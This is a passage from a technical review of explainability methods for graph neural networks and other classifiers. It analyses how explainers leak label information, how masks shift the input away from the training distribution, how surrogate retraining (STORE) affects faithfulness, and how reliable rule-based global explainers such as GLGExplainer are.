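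The pattern was similar for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% when measured with EVAL-X, with only two classes. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations for 50 X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and the next best method 2.29, though these rankings measure plausibility.

A second lemma concerns features that decide which other features matter. In one of the paper's examples, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a doctor should look at heart imaging or a chest X-ray. A jointly trained selector can leave out the blood test, because selecting the heart imaging already reveals the test result. On three synthetic datasets with such a deciding feature, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. But REAL-X also made more irrelevant selections, 10.7% against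 INVASE's 1.3% on one dataset.

EVAL-X is an auxiliary model and could be wrong. Jethani and colleagues checked it on the synthetic data by training 2,048 networks, one for every subset of the 11 features. EVAL-X's scores (areas under the ROC curve) were at most 0.03 lower than those from the separate networks, and REAL-X ranked first with both.

### Leakage through a missing value

The 2021 lemmas apply if there are no more classes than features, or if each branch of a decision uses a different set of features. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) show in *Hide&Seek* that encoding requires neither condition. They study switch features, which affect the output only through the range their value falls in.

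In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The explainer hides a feature by setting it to zero. If the selector hides the temperature on every warm day, the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". Its predictions stay just as accurate and the penalty falls, so the selector scores better on the training objective by hiding the one feature that decides the outcome. The proof covers classification with any number of classes and regression, where the output is a number.

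Ellinson and colleagues also show that some solution that beats the intended one omits the switch feature at least as often as the switch falls in its most common range. Training need not reach this solution, but in their experiments it came close. The switch had two equally likely ranges, so the predicted rate of omission was 50%. INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Across the three datasets, INVASE found 83% to 90% of the important features, and correcting the switch alone would have raised this to over 99%.

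Their remedy keeps the joint training but replaces hidden values with random draws from the feature's own distribution, so no fixed value marks a feature as hidden. Strictly, the draws must also fit the features that remain visible, or an unlikely combination could reveal the replacement. Hide&Seek uses simpler, independent draws. Even when features were strongly correlated, it identified the switch more than 99.4% of the time, about as often as REAL-X did on uncorrelated data.

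### Selecting only the evidence for one class

Training an evaluator on random masks does not catch every explanation that reveals the answer by what it selects. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that gets such explanations past EVAL-X on film reviews. The method picks words or word fragments by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, and uses no other information from the model. Explanations of ten such items reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, too high for the test to flag them as encoded. The selected words are genuine evidence, but the method used the predicted label to choose them and left out contrary words. An evaluator trained only on random masks is not trained to account for that omission.

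Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analyse this problem for explanations that depend on a class. Suppose a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note records that the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation for "will return" could omit "denies", which might make the chance appear to be 80%.

An explanation made with the true label can provably predict that label better than the full input does. An explanation made with the predicted class cannot do so on average, because the prediction comes from the input. But for an individual input, it can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

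In tests on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes, many methods that used the true label scored higher with part of the input than with all of it. The proposed alternative selects features that preserve the probabilities of all classes. When the other methods used the predicted class, this alternative scored best on the heart and retinal data, but LIME and a variant of SHAP did slightly better on the notes.

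### What carries over to graph neural networks

None of these experiments involved a GNN. Joint encoding needs a predictor that can learn the code, and most post-hoc GNN explainers do not have one. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer pass their masked graphs to the frozen target GNN, which cannot learn that edge A stands for a house.

Even when the GNN is frozen, a selector can sometimes encode the answer in its choice of edges. The GNN was not trained on isolated edges, so it might happen to classify edge A alone as a house and edge B alone as a ring. A selector could exploit these classifications, but it could not train the GNN to make them. Jethani and colleagues (2021) describe the same trade-off, in which the original predictor receives unfamiliar inputs, while a new predictor can learn to decode the mask.

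Graphs also limit the codes an explainer can use. A GNN ignores the order in which the nodes are numbered, so if all nodes had the same features, A alone would produce the same output as B alone. The explainer would then need a different code, such as selecting one edge for a house and two separate edges for a ring. A dropped edge also looks the same as an edge that was never there, so its absence is informative only if the edge would normally be present, as it is when every graph contains both A and B.

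*RAW-Explainer* (2025), a post-hoc method for GNNs that predict missing links in knowledge graphs, may be an exception to the frozen-target rule because it can score its masks with a separate evaluator GNN instead of the target. The 2021 argument could apply if the evaluator were trained together with the mask learner. Training the evaluator on random masks would prevent the form of the problem that comes from joint training. RelEx already does something similar by fitting its surrogate GNN to randomly sampled subgraphs.

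An explainer can also reveal the answer without a second network, by keeping only the evidence for one side. Suppose a GNN adds up evidence for and against a molecule being toxic. One group of atoms adds 2 to the log-odds of "toxic" and another subtracts 1.92, so the GNN gives "toxic" a probability of 0.52. If the explainer keeps only the first group, the probability rises to 0.88.

| Quantity | Both groups | First group only |
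|---|---|---|
| Probability of "toxic" | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| GNNExplainer's prediction loss | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| PGExplainer's prediction loss | 0.69 | 1.08 |

GNNExplainer's loss rewards the one-sided explanation because it uses only the probability of the predicted class, whereas PGExplainer's loss compares the probabilities of all classes and so penalises that explanation. Fidelity− would be −0.36, which looks better than a perfect match if lower values count as better. The example follows from the loss functions and does not show how often trained GNNs behave this way.

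### Trivial solutions of the graph information bottleneck

There is also a theoretical result specific to graphs. It concerns the graph information bottleneck, a principle that researchers often use to justify GNN explainers. An explanation G′ should reveal little about the graph G but leave little doubt about the label Y:

minimise I(G; G′) + α · H(Y | G′)

Here I is shared information, H is remaining uncertainty, and α sets the balance between them. The average size of G′ is also limited. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) prove in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that this objective has trivial solutions, in which G′ reveals the class but nothing else about the graph.

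The theorem assumes that some class assignment h(G) contains everything the graph reveals about the label. This holds whenever the graph fully determines the label. The proof starts from an optimal explanation G* and constructs a replacement. For each graph, the new explainer looks only at h(G), then draws at random from the explanations that the old explainer gives to graphs with that value. Explanations and labels occur together as often as before, so H(Y | G′) is unchanged. The first term cannot increase:

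I(G; G′) = I(h(G); G*) ≤ I(G; G*)

The replacement is therefore also optimal, although it depends on the graph only through its class.

In the two-edge example, suppose the motif is equally likely to be in any of 16 places. An explanation that shows the motif in its place reveals five bits, one for the class and four for the place. Keeping A or B as a code for the class reveals only one bit. Both leave no doubt about the label, but the code scores better on the objective because it doesn't reveal where the motif is.

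The theorem is less directly relevant to actual explainers than it may seem. Its replacement can give a graph an explanation taken from another graph, with edges the first graph lacks. An explainer that can only remove edges cannot do this. It could use the code only if suitable edges were already present, as A and B are.

Huang, Shirani and Luo propose a modified objective that brings in the target GNN, f:

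minimise I(G; G′) + α · CE(Y, f(G′))

CE is the cross-entropy between the label and the target's prediction for the explanation. A code now helps only if the target can decode it. They note that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already used this form, but as an approximation to the original objective. The theorem therefore does not show that either explainer's actual loss has trivial solutions. They also do not prove that the modified objective rules out trivial solutions, since the target might happen to classify A and B in the required way.

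Their experiments evaluate a new explainer, K-FactExplainer, and do not test for trivial solutions. K-FactExplainer combines several selectors like PGExplainer's, using weights that another network computes from the whole graph. This design addresses a different problem, PGExplainer's inability to choose between two distant motifs.

On a dataset with two possible motifs per class, the top-ranked edges covered 71.2% of the best-matched motif with three selectors, compared with 43.3% for PGExplainer. On MUTAG, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.843 to 0.915. The main results also show a rise from 0.566 to 0.821 on BA-2motifs, but this gain is doubtful because the score on that dataset never exceeds 0.588 in a separate table covering 1 to 60 selectors. These scores measure plausibility. The gains are also not evidence for the modified objective, because PGExplainer already compares its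 explanations with the target's output.

### Evidence introduced by the mask

A soft mask can mislead even with a frozen target and no selector, because its fractional values may add a signal that the original graph lacked. This problem, called introduced evidence, is known from work on images. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) showed that a mask could alter an image in ways almost invisible to a person and still destroy a classifier's confident prediction of "tabby cat". Such a mask does not show which parts of the image matter. Dabkowski and Gal made these artefacts harder to produce by blurring the masked areas and penalising masks that were not smooth, but acknowledged that some could remain.

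An invented GNN shows how the same thing could happen on a graph. Suppose it sums the messages from a node's neighbours, each equal to 1, and one of its hidden units computes:

unit = ReLU(1 − |2d − 5|)

On an ordinary graph, d is the number of neighbours, which is always a whole number, so the unit outputs zero and its effect on the prediction never appears in training. If a node's three edges have mask weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the sum is 2.5 and the unit outputs 1. If the next layer happens to connect this unit to the predicted class, the mask raises the prediction with a signal that no selection of whole edges could produce. Gradient descent can find such values because it adjusts the mask weights to raise the prediction.

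Yuan and colleagues base their warning about fractional weights on the image result. GNNExplainer is vulnerable to this problem because its penalties encourage weights near 0 or 1 but don't guarantee them. Himmelhuber and colleagues also list CF-GNNExplainer among the methods with soft masks. PGExplainer and GraphMask use random sampling to approximate hard masks, which Yuan and colleagues say largely reduces the problem.

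That assessment seems too favorable for PGExplainer's original settings. Even at its lowest temperature, 2, an edge with a selection probability of 0.5 gets a weight within 0.1 of 0 or 1 only about 2% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the figure would be 89%.

A final cut-off removes the fractional values from the explanation, but they may already have influenced which edges received high weights. In the invented example, all three edges would survive a threshold of 0.5, but the unit that raised the prediction would return to zero. One could test for this by changing the weights slightly without reordering the edges. A large change in the prediction would suggest that it depended on the exact values.

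Methods that use hard masks throughout the search avoid the problem. ZORRO adds one node or feature at a time and fills the rest with random noise, while Causal Screening adds the edge with the largest effect on the prediction at each step. Both are greedy, so an early choice can prevent them from finding the best combination. Hard masks also do not prevent encoding, because a mask of only zeros and ones, like INVASE's, is enough for the two-edge code.

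## STORE, which retrains the network before explaining it

Fractional edge weights can change a GNN's prediction even when the right edges have higher weights than the rest. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Binary to Continuous* with a GCN trained on BA-2motifs, where every edge has a weight of 1. They took a graph that the GCN classified correctly and gave the motif's edges a weight of 0.9 and all other edges a weight of 0.3. The GCN changed its prediction, even though a successful explainer would produce a mask much like this one. Over the whole dataset, the GCN's accuracy stayed high only when both weights were close to 1.

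STORE retrains the GNN on weighted graphs and then explains the retrained version. After retraining, masked inputs resemble the training data, but the network being explained is no longer the one that made the prediction.

### Why the right mask can give the wrong prediction

A one-layer GNN that adds up neighbours' numbers gives a total of 12 for a house and 10 for a five-node ring. Suppose it predicts "house" for any total above 11. If all six edges of the house have a weight of 0.9, the total is 10.8 and the GNN predicts "ring", although every edge is almost intact.

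The losses of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer penalise the correct mask if it changes the prediction. Gradient descent then moves towards masks that restore the prediction, perhaps by giving weight back to irrelevant edges. The size penalty makes this worse because it pushes most weights towards zero, far from anything in the training data.

In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to multiplying messages by mask weights. The GNN's internal representation of the graph shifted even when they used reference explanations as masks, so a badly trained explainer could not be the cause. Each multiplication shrinks the message, and the effect builds up over the layers. In a GNN that adds up messages, a signal that crosses three edges with weights of 0.3 arrives at 2.7% of its original strength.

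Hard masks avoid fractional weights, but a small fragment also differs from the graphs the network was trained on. A nitro group has two edges, while the average molecule in MUTAG has about 31.

### Building a more typical graph around the explanation

Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, leave the target GNN unchanged and alter the graph it receives. Their method takes the explanation from graph a, joins it to the background of a randomly chosen graph b with a few random edges, and passes the combination to the target. If M is the mask on each graph, the edge weights are:

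edges of a: λ · M(a)

edges of b: 1 − λ · M(b)

With λ = 1, the combination contains the explanation of a and everything in b except b's explanation. Mixing graphs this way raised PGExplainer's AUC against the planted motif from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2motifs. The GNN's embedding of the mixed graph was also closer to its embedding of the original graph, with a cosine similarity of 0.901, compared with 0.579 for the motif alone.

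Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing brings the input closer to the distribution of the original graphs. The proof assumes that the explainer has already separated motif from background, and that the two occur independently. Early in training the masks are still arbitrary, so the "background" of b includes much of its motif.

STORE's own parameter study also fits poorly with the idea that the explanation stays intact against a typical background. AUC on BA-2motifs was highest at λ = 0.1, where the explanation's edges have weights of at most 0.1 and every edge of b, including those in its motif, has a weight of at least 0.9. The target GNN's input is then mostly another graph.

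Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* that real graphs may violate the independence assumption. In their tests on Benzene, MixupExplainer scored 0.611 and plain PGExplainer 0.793.

ProxyExplainer instead trains a generator to build a more typical graph around each explanation. A selector like PGExplainer's first chooses the explanation. One autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, rebuilds the explanation, and another rebuilds the rest of the graph with some random variation. The target GNN then classifies the sum of the two, called a proxy graph.

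The researchers checked whether proxy graphs are typical by comparing their degrees, clustering and spectra (a summary of overall structure) with those of the original graphs. On MUTAG, the total discrepancy was 1.032 for the reference explanations alone, 0.813 for PGExplainer's explanations and 0.317 for the proxy graphs.

However, the generator is an auxiliary model that also affects the result. Its main loss compares the proxy graph with the original, edge by edge. If both autoencoders reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the proxy would equal the original graph whatever the selector chose, and the target's prediction would not depend on that choice. The method therefore relies on the generator changing the rest of the graph by a suitable amount, and a different generator could favour different edges.

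ProxyExplainer's advantage also depended on the experiment. The ProxyExplainer paper reports an AUC of 0.977 on MUTAG, with a standard deviation of 0.009. When Chen, Ni and colleagues trained a new GCN for each of ten seeds, its AUC averaged 0.614, with a standard deviation of 0.232. MixupExplainer's AUC fell less, from 0.863 to 0.799. Chen, Ni and colleagues also point out that both methods still pass fractional edge weights to a GNN that was never trained on them.

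### STORE's training loop

STORE addresses the weights by changing the GNN. It begins by training an ordinary explainer, such as PGExplainer, on the target GNN, and then repeats three steps:

1. In each training graph, mark the explainer's top-ranked edges as the explanation. The first round marks 90% of the edges, the next 70% and the last 50%.
2. Give every edge a random weight, with a higher average for marked edges, and train a GNN on the weighted graphs.
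3. Train a new explainer on this GNN, using the original graphs.

The loop starts with large explanations because the GNN is still fairly reliable when most edges keep their weight. Each round then prepares the GNN for a smaller explanation.

The random weights come from two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, cut off at 0 and 1. The user chooses the gap Δμ between their averages and the probability α that a marked edge gets a lower weight than an unmarked one. These choices determine σ:

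σ = Δμ / ( √2 · |Φ⁻¹(α)| )

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With a gap of 0.5 and an α of 0.1%, σ is 0.11, and the average weights are about 0.75 for marked edges and 0.25 for the others.

In the 2025 version, the loop returned both the retrained GNN and its explainer. The 2026 revision, *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, returns only the explainer and calls the retrained GNN a surrogate. This matters for faithfulness because the explanations describe the model in use if a developer deploys the retrained GNN, but may describe the surrogate instead if the original GNN stays in use.

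### Labels instead of the target's outputs

The surrogate in Distill n' Explain learns from the target GNN's outputs. STORE's surrogate learns from the dataset's class labels:

loss = −Σ log q(y | graph)

Here q is the probability the surrogate assigns to the true class y. In the 2025 version, the sum runs over both the original and the weighted graphs.

The two kinds of training conflict wherever the target is wrong, for example if it gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.8 for a molecule that the dataset labels harmless.

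| Surrogate's probability of "mutagenic" | Loss against the label | Loss against the target's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in the target | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.33 |

The surrogate is trained on the labels, so the loss penalizes it for matching the target's prediction on any graph that the target misclassifies. The original GCNs misclassified 21.3% of MUTAG's training graphs. The target influences the weighted graphs only through the edges that the explainer marks.

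In the terms of *GraphFramEx*, STORE aims to explain the model but trains its surrogate on the phenomenon. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) deliberately goes further in this direction. It trains new GNNs only on the subgraphs that an explainer selects, and scores the explainer by how well these GNNs perform under a shift in the data. An explainer can therefore score well by selecting subgraphs that contain real evidence about the label, even if the original GNN did not use that evidence.

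### What retraining gained

Chen and colleagues added STORE to several explainers and compared the AUC before and after, averaged over ten GCNs.

| Explainer | BA-2motifs, alone | BA-2motifs, with STORE | MUTAG, alone | MUTAG, with STORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.515 | 0.528 | 0.707 | 0.720 |
| PGExplainer | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.533 | 0.774 |
| MixupExplainer | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.799 | 0.783 |
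| ProxyExplainer | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.614 | 0.615 |

PGExplainer's gain on MUTAG is by far the largest. That gain is about 2.3 standard errors, based on PGExplainer's variation between seeds and treating the runs with and without STORE as independent. PGExplainer's gain on BA-2motifs is less than one standard error. MixupExplainer without retraining still scored higher on both datasets than PGExplainer with STORE.

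A control experiment suggests that retraining helps by making the new GNN rely more on the edges the explainer chose, not only by training it on fractional weights. When Chen and colleagues drew all the weights at random, ignoring the explainer, PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG was 0.513, slightly lower than with no retraining. It also fell on BA-2motifs and Fluoride-Carbonyl. The gains appeared only when the edges the explainer had chosen got higher weights.

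STORE's surrogate trains on true labels and on weights that depend on the explainer's choices, so, unlike a frozen target, it could also learn a code in which the choice of edges reveals the class. The rise in AUC suggests that the explainer moved towards the reference groups rather than an arbitrary code. Training on unweighted graphs as well, where no code exists, should limit this effect. An evaluator like EVAL-X, trained on randomly weighted graphs, could test for such a code.

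### How far the surrogate agrees with the original

The 2026 revision compares the original GCNs with their surrogates on unweighted test graphs.

| Measure | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Same prediction, if errors were independent | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Overlap of explanations | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |
| IoU of explanations | 81.9% | 72.6% | 76.3% |

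On MUTAG, the original GCNs classified 77.1% of the test graphs correctly, and the surrogates 78.6%. Since their predictions agreed on 80.3% of the graphs, both must have been right on about 68.0% and both wrong on about 12.3%. The surrogates therefore matched about 88% of the originals' correct predictions but only about 54% of their mistakes. For nearly half of the molecules that the originals misclassified, explaining the surrogate means explaining the opposite prediction. Such differences are to be expected from a surrogate trained on labels.

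The 65.5% baseline is also easy to beat. Some molecules are easy for any GNN to classify, so two unrelated GNNs trained on the same labels would agree more often than if their errors were independent. A better baseline would be the rate of agreement with a GNN trained from scratch with another seed.

The main measure for explanations is intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two ten-edge explanations that share eight edges have an IoU of 8/12, or 67%. The simpler overlap score divides the number of shared edges by the size of one explanation, which gives 8/10, or 80%.

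How much agreement to expect by chance depends on k, the fraction of edges that each explanation keeps. Two random selections share about k² of all the edges and together cover 2k − k², so:

IoU expected by chance ≈ k / (2 − k)

This is 82% for k = 0.9, 54% for k = 0.7 and 33% for k = 0.5. Chen and colleagues do not state k for this comparison, but the MUTAG figures rule out two of the three values in the training schedule. With k = 0.9, two explanations of the same graph must overlap by at least 89%. With k = 0.7, they must overlap by at least 57%, and an average overlap of 76.8% then allows an average IoU of at most 67.5%. Only 0.5 fits, unless they used a smaller value from outside the schedule. The reported 72.6% is thus at least twice the chance level. (On BA-2motifs, the reported figures are almost exactly what random selections would give with k = 0.9, though k would then have to differ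 between datasets.)

On MUTAG, the overlap varies widely from one pair of explanations to another. If k is 0.5 and every pair overlapped by at least the 50% expected by chance, the average IoU could not exceed 69%. The reported average is higher, so some pairs must overlap less than random selections would. For example, both averages would result if two-thirds of the pairs were identical and the rest shared 31% of their edges.

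Agreement is measured against the explanations that STORE is supposed to improve, and PGExplainer's original explanations on MUTAG had an AUC of only 0.533. High agreement and a large gain in AUC are both possible because the reference groups make up only a few of a molecule's edges. Two explanations can share most of their top half and still rank those few edges very differently. But agreement with the original explanations is weak evidence that the surrogate works like the original network, because STORE's own premise is that those explanations are unreliable.

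Chen and colleagues also compared the gradients of both GNNs on example graphs and found that they highlighted similar edges. This comparison is more direct because gradients don't require a trained explainer, but a few examples aren't enough to show how often the gradients agree.

### A habit that retraining may remove

A heat map of accuracy on MUTAG raises a more serious doubt, because it shows that the original GCN could stay accurate when the reference groups had low weights. Chen and colleagues suspect that the GCN was using spurious background structure. After retraining, it was more accurate on graphs in which only the explanation's edges had high weights, and they conclude that it had learned to focus on the explanation.

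Retraining helps someone who wants a better GNN, but it may remove the original GNN's reliance on background, which may be the most important finding for someone who wants to know why that GNN made its predictions. A faithful explanation of the original would highlight the background and get a low AUC. Part of the rise in AUC from 0.533 to 0.774 could therefore reflect a change in the GNN instead of a better explanation of it.

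An invented example shows how this could happen without changing a single prediction on ordinary graphs. Suppose that nitro groups and certain carbon rings always occur together in a dataset. Let n and r be the edge weights on the nitro group and the rings, and let a positive score mean "mutagenic":

original GNN: n + 3r − 2

retrained GNN: 3n + r − 2

| Input | Original GNN | Retrained GNN |
|---|---|---|
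| Both present, all weights 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither present | −2 | −2 |
| Nitro group at 0.75, rings at 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nitro group removed | 1 | −1 |
| Rings removed | −1 | 1 |

The original GNN depends mainly on the rings. If the first explainer mistakenly marks the nitro group, the original GNN misclassifies the weighted graph in the third row, and retraining corrects the error by shifting the GNN's reliance to the nitro group. The new explainer then highlights the nitro group, which is correct only for the retrained GNN. If the first explainer had correctly marked the rings, the original GNN would have classified the weighted graph correctly, leaving no error for retraining to correct.

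Training the surrogate on the target's outputs would not solve this, because the two GNNs agree on every ordinary graph. One would have to intervene on the original GNN, for instance by replacing the atoms of a nitro group, as Proszewska and colleagues did with boron and indole, and check whether its prediction changes in the same way as the surrogate's.

### Proposition 4.1 and its assumptions

The 2026 revision defends the surrogate with Proposition 4.1, which states that the original and retrained GNNs have the same explanation if the task has only one valid explanation and both GNNs are close to the best possible accuracy. The proof relies on a theorem from *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. That paper stresses that explaining a task and explaining a classifier are different problems. For example, a classifier that ignores its input is easy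 to explain even if the task is not.

Assuming a single explanation excludes the troublesome case, in which a task has more than one. If background structure predicts the label as well as the reference group does, the task has two explanations, and two accurate GNNs can use different ones. In BA-2motifs, too, either the triangle or the square inside a house is enough to distinguish the house from a five-node ring.

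The proof also requires that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation. Suppose that in MUTAG, NO₂ explains one molecule and NH₂ explains another. A molecule with both groups would then need NO₂ alone as its explanation and also NH₂ alone, which is impossible.

The accuracy assumption can be checked with numbers. The theorem limits η, the information in a GNN's prediction that the task's explanation leaves unaccounted for:

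η = h(τ) + τ, with τ = ( 2√2 · ε* + √ξ )² / 2

Here h is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event, and ε* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. The term ξ is the GNN's excess error plus an allowance for the error of a classifier that uses only the explanation.

The original GCNs had an error rate of 22.9% on MUTAG. If the lowest possible rate is 10% and the task has a perfect explanation, the excess error is 0.129 and the allowance is 0.134, which give a τ of 0.32 and an η of 1.22 bits. A two-class prediction contains at most 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Assuming a lowest rate of 5% only reduces η to 0.98 bits. There is also little reason to call the GCNs' 77.1% accuracy near-optimal, since the GNN that Luo and colleagues explained in the original PGExplainer experiments reached 87% on MUTAG.

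### Changing the mask and keeping the GNN

*NICE* offers a way to reduce the distribution shift without retraining. Instead of shrinking a message towards zero, it replaces part of the message with random noise of the same size:

new message = √ρ · message + √(1 − ρ) · noise

The message is intact at ρ = 1 and entirely noise at ρ = 0. Its expected squared size is the same for every ρ, so the signal does not fade from layer to layer. The explainer then looks for a small set of messages that, when restored, reliably bring back the target's original prediction.

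On two B-XAIC tasks that involve counting or measuring rings in molecules, NICE had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84 against the reference atoms and bonds, while the best of the other explainers reached 0.75 and 0.71. These scores again measure plausibility.

Noise masks may have a weakness, because in this test they barely distinguished reference explanations from random ones. With reference explanations on the ring-counting task, support for the original prediction fell by 0.57 with ordinary masks and by only 0.02 with noise. With random explanations of the same size, it fell by 0.59 and 0.04. On the other task, noise reduced support by 0.14 with reference explanations and by 0.13 with random ones. Noise kept the GNN close to its normal behaviour, but the loss of support was almost the same whichever edges the mask protected.

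## GLGExplainer and GnnXemplar, which turn a whole network into rules

A global explanation describes how a GNN treats a whole class, such as "the GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it contains an NO₂ group". A chemist can compare such a rule with what is known about mutagens, and a developer can notice that the GNN relies on a shortcut without reading thousands of subgraphs. But a short rule has to account for every prediction in the class, and most methods derive it from the GNN's behaviour using several auxiliary models in sequence.

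### From subgraphs to a formula

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLGExplainer, which describes each class with a Boolean formula. It builds these formulas from the target GNN's predictions and local explanations from another explainer, which was PGExplainer in the paper's experiments.

GLGExplainer first drops the edges that PGExplainer gave low weights and treats each remaining connected piece as one local explanation. For two of the three datasets, it sets the cut-off at the first edge weight that differs by at least 40% from the one ranked above it. If PGExplainer ranks the wrong edges highly, or the cut-off splits a motif, every later step uses the wrong pieces.

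A new GNN then turns each piece into a vector e of ten numbers. GLGExplainer learns a few reference vectors p, called prototypes, which each stand for a concept such as "house". It measures how close a piece is to a prototype like this, with ε a small constant:

closeness = log[ (‖e − p‖² + 1) / (‖e − p‖² + ε) ]

The value is large when the piece lies on the prototype and near zero when it is far away. Each piece counts only towards its closest prototype, so a piece almost halfway between two concepts is treated as a clear example of one. Dissimilar pieces can also end up in the same cluster.

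Next, a small network, the surrogate, learns to predict the GNN's output from the list of concepts present in a graph. This step introduces distillation error. If two graphs contain the same concepts but the GNN puts them in different classes, no surrogate can match both predictions.

Finally, GLGExplainer lists the combinations of concepts for which the surrogate predicts a class and joins them into a formula, such as "(house AND grid AND NOT wheel) OR (house AND wheel AND NOT grid)". The formula can differ from the surrogate if the surrogate uses more than the presence or absence of each concept. When Azzolin and colleagues let pieces belong partly to several concepts, the surrogate still matched the GNN well, but the formulas were less than half as faithful.

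Readers need pictures to understand a formula over learned concepts, so GLGExplainer illustrates each concept with the subgraph closest to its prototype. That subgraph may not resemble the others in its cluster.

### How errors compound or disappear

Suppose a GNN labels 1,000 molecules mutagenic, each because of an NO₂ group, and every step of the explanation is right 90% of the time.

| Link | Molecules still explained correctly |
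|---|---|
| PGExplainer selects the NO₂ group | 900 |
| The piece joins the right cluster | 810 |
| The surrogate reproduces the GNN's prediction | 729 |
| The formula reproduces the surrogate's prediction | 656 |
| The molecule contains the subgraph drawn for the concept | 590 |

Five fairly good steps give a rule that holds for 59% of the molecules, if the errors are independent.

They need not be, because the surrogate learns from the GNN's predictions and can compensate for earlier mistakes. Suppose PGExplainer instead selects a carbon ring in all 1,000 mutagenic molecules and never in a harmless one, even though harmless molecules also contain rings. The clusters are perfectly clean, and the surrogate learns "ring means mutagenic". The formula matches every prediction but gives the wrong reason each time. This is possible because PGExplainer takes the GNN's embeddings as input, and they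 contain information about the class.

The original experiments contain a milder case. On BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset of graphs with houses, grids and wheels, Azzolin and colleagues varied the number of concepts. They measured purity, the share of a cluster's pieces that show its most common motif. With two concepts, average purity was 0.42 and the surrogate matched 93% of the GNN's predictions. With six, purity doubled to 0.84 but agreement rose only to 95%, so agreement gave little indication of whether the concepts were meaningful.

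Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the local explanations "has a direct effect on the Fidelity", and suggest using fidelity to judge local explainers. But the ring example shows that local explanations can differ between classes, as high fidelity requires, without showing what the GNN based its predictions on.

### The original results

The third dataset, besides BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity (the larger of the two collections called MUTAG), records face-to-face contacts in a hospital. The GNN has to tell from a person's contacts whether that person is a doctor or a nurse. These are the results on test data:

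| Dataset | GNN's accuracy | Surrogate's agreement with the GNN | Formula's accuracy | Concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 99% | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| Mutagenicity | 86% | 81% | 79% | 100% |
| Hospital contacts | 86% | 85% | 85% | 78% |

The agreement column, which the paper calls fidelity, describes the surrogate, and the formula's accuracy is measured against the true labels, so neither compares the formula with the GNN. On Mutagenicity, the formula is right 79% of the time and the GNN 86%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 65% to 93% of molecules.

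The Mutagenicity formula also leaves out a lot. It has only two concepts, NO₂ and "others", and amounts to "mutagenic if PGExplainer's selection includes NO₂". The perfect purity means less than it seems to, because any piece that matched no reference motif received the label "others".

The best evidence that GLGExplainer describes the GNN, and not just the dataset, is that its formula reproduces one of the GNN's errors. In BAMultiShapes, graphs with exactly two of the three shapes belong to class 1, and graphs with all three belong to class 0. The GNN misclassified every training graph with all three shapes, and GLGExplainer's formula also put them in class 1. A formula fitted to the labels would probably have put them in class 0.

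### Scoring the rules as a reader sees them

In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-tested GLGExplainer on graph classification, the task it was designed for. They replaced each concept with the subgraph drawn for it, searched whole graphs for those subgraphs, and compared the resulting predictions with the GNN's. They counted a prediction as wrong if no class's rule applied or more than one did.

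Agreement was 31% on BAMultiShapes, 39% on Mutagenicity and 0% on IMDB. GLGExplainer produced no rules for BBBP, a dataset of molecules. Geng and colleagues attribute the low scores to subgraphs that represent the GNN's decisions poorly or match no graph in the dataset. The rules can also conflict. On Mutagenicity, the subgraph for one class was part of the subgraph for the other, so any molecule containing the larger subgraph satisfied both rules.

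This test is strict because GLGExplainer offers each picture as an example of a cluster, not as a definition. But a reader with only the formula and the pictures has nothing else to apply. The test would also reveal the flaw in the carbon-ring rule, because it checks the whole molecule for rings and would find them in harmless molecules too.

Low agreement is easier to interpret here than moderate agreement. GraphTrail, another rule-based explainer, scored exactly 50% on BBBP. None of its subgraphs was chemically valid, and it had rules for only one class, so it assigned every molecule to the other class by default. This produced a score of 50% because the metric weights both classes equally.

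### GnnXemplar's representative nodes

Concepts based on repeated subgraphs suit small molecules, but in a large network with detailed node features, the same subgraph rarely occurs twice. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore look for repetition in the GNN's embedding space. Their method, GnnXemplar, explains node classification through exemplars, which are nodes that represent many others.

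Node v represents node u if v is among the five nodes closest to u that the GNN puts in the same class. The aim is to cover as many nodes as possible with few exemplars:

coverage = training nodes represented by at least one exemplar / all training nodes

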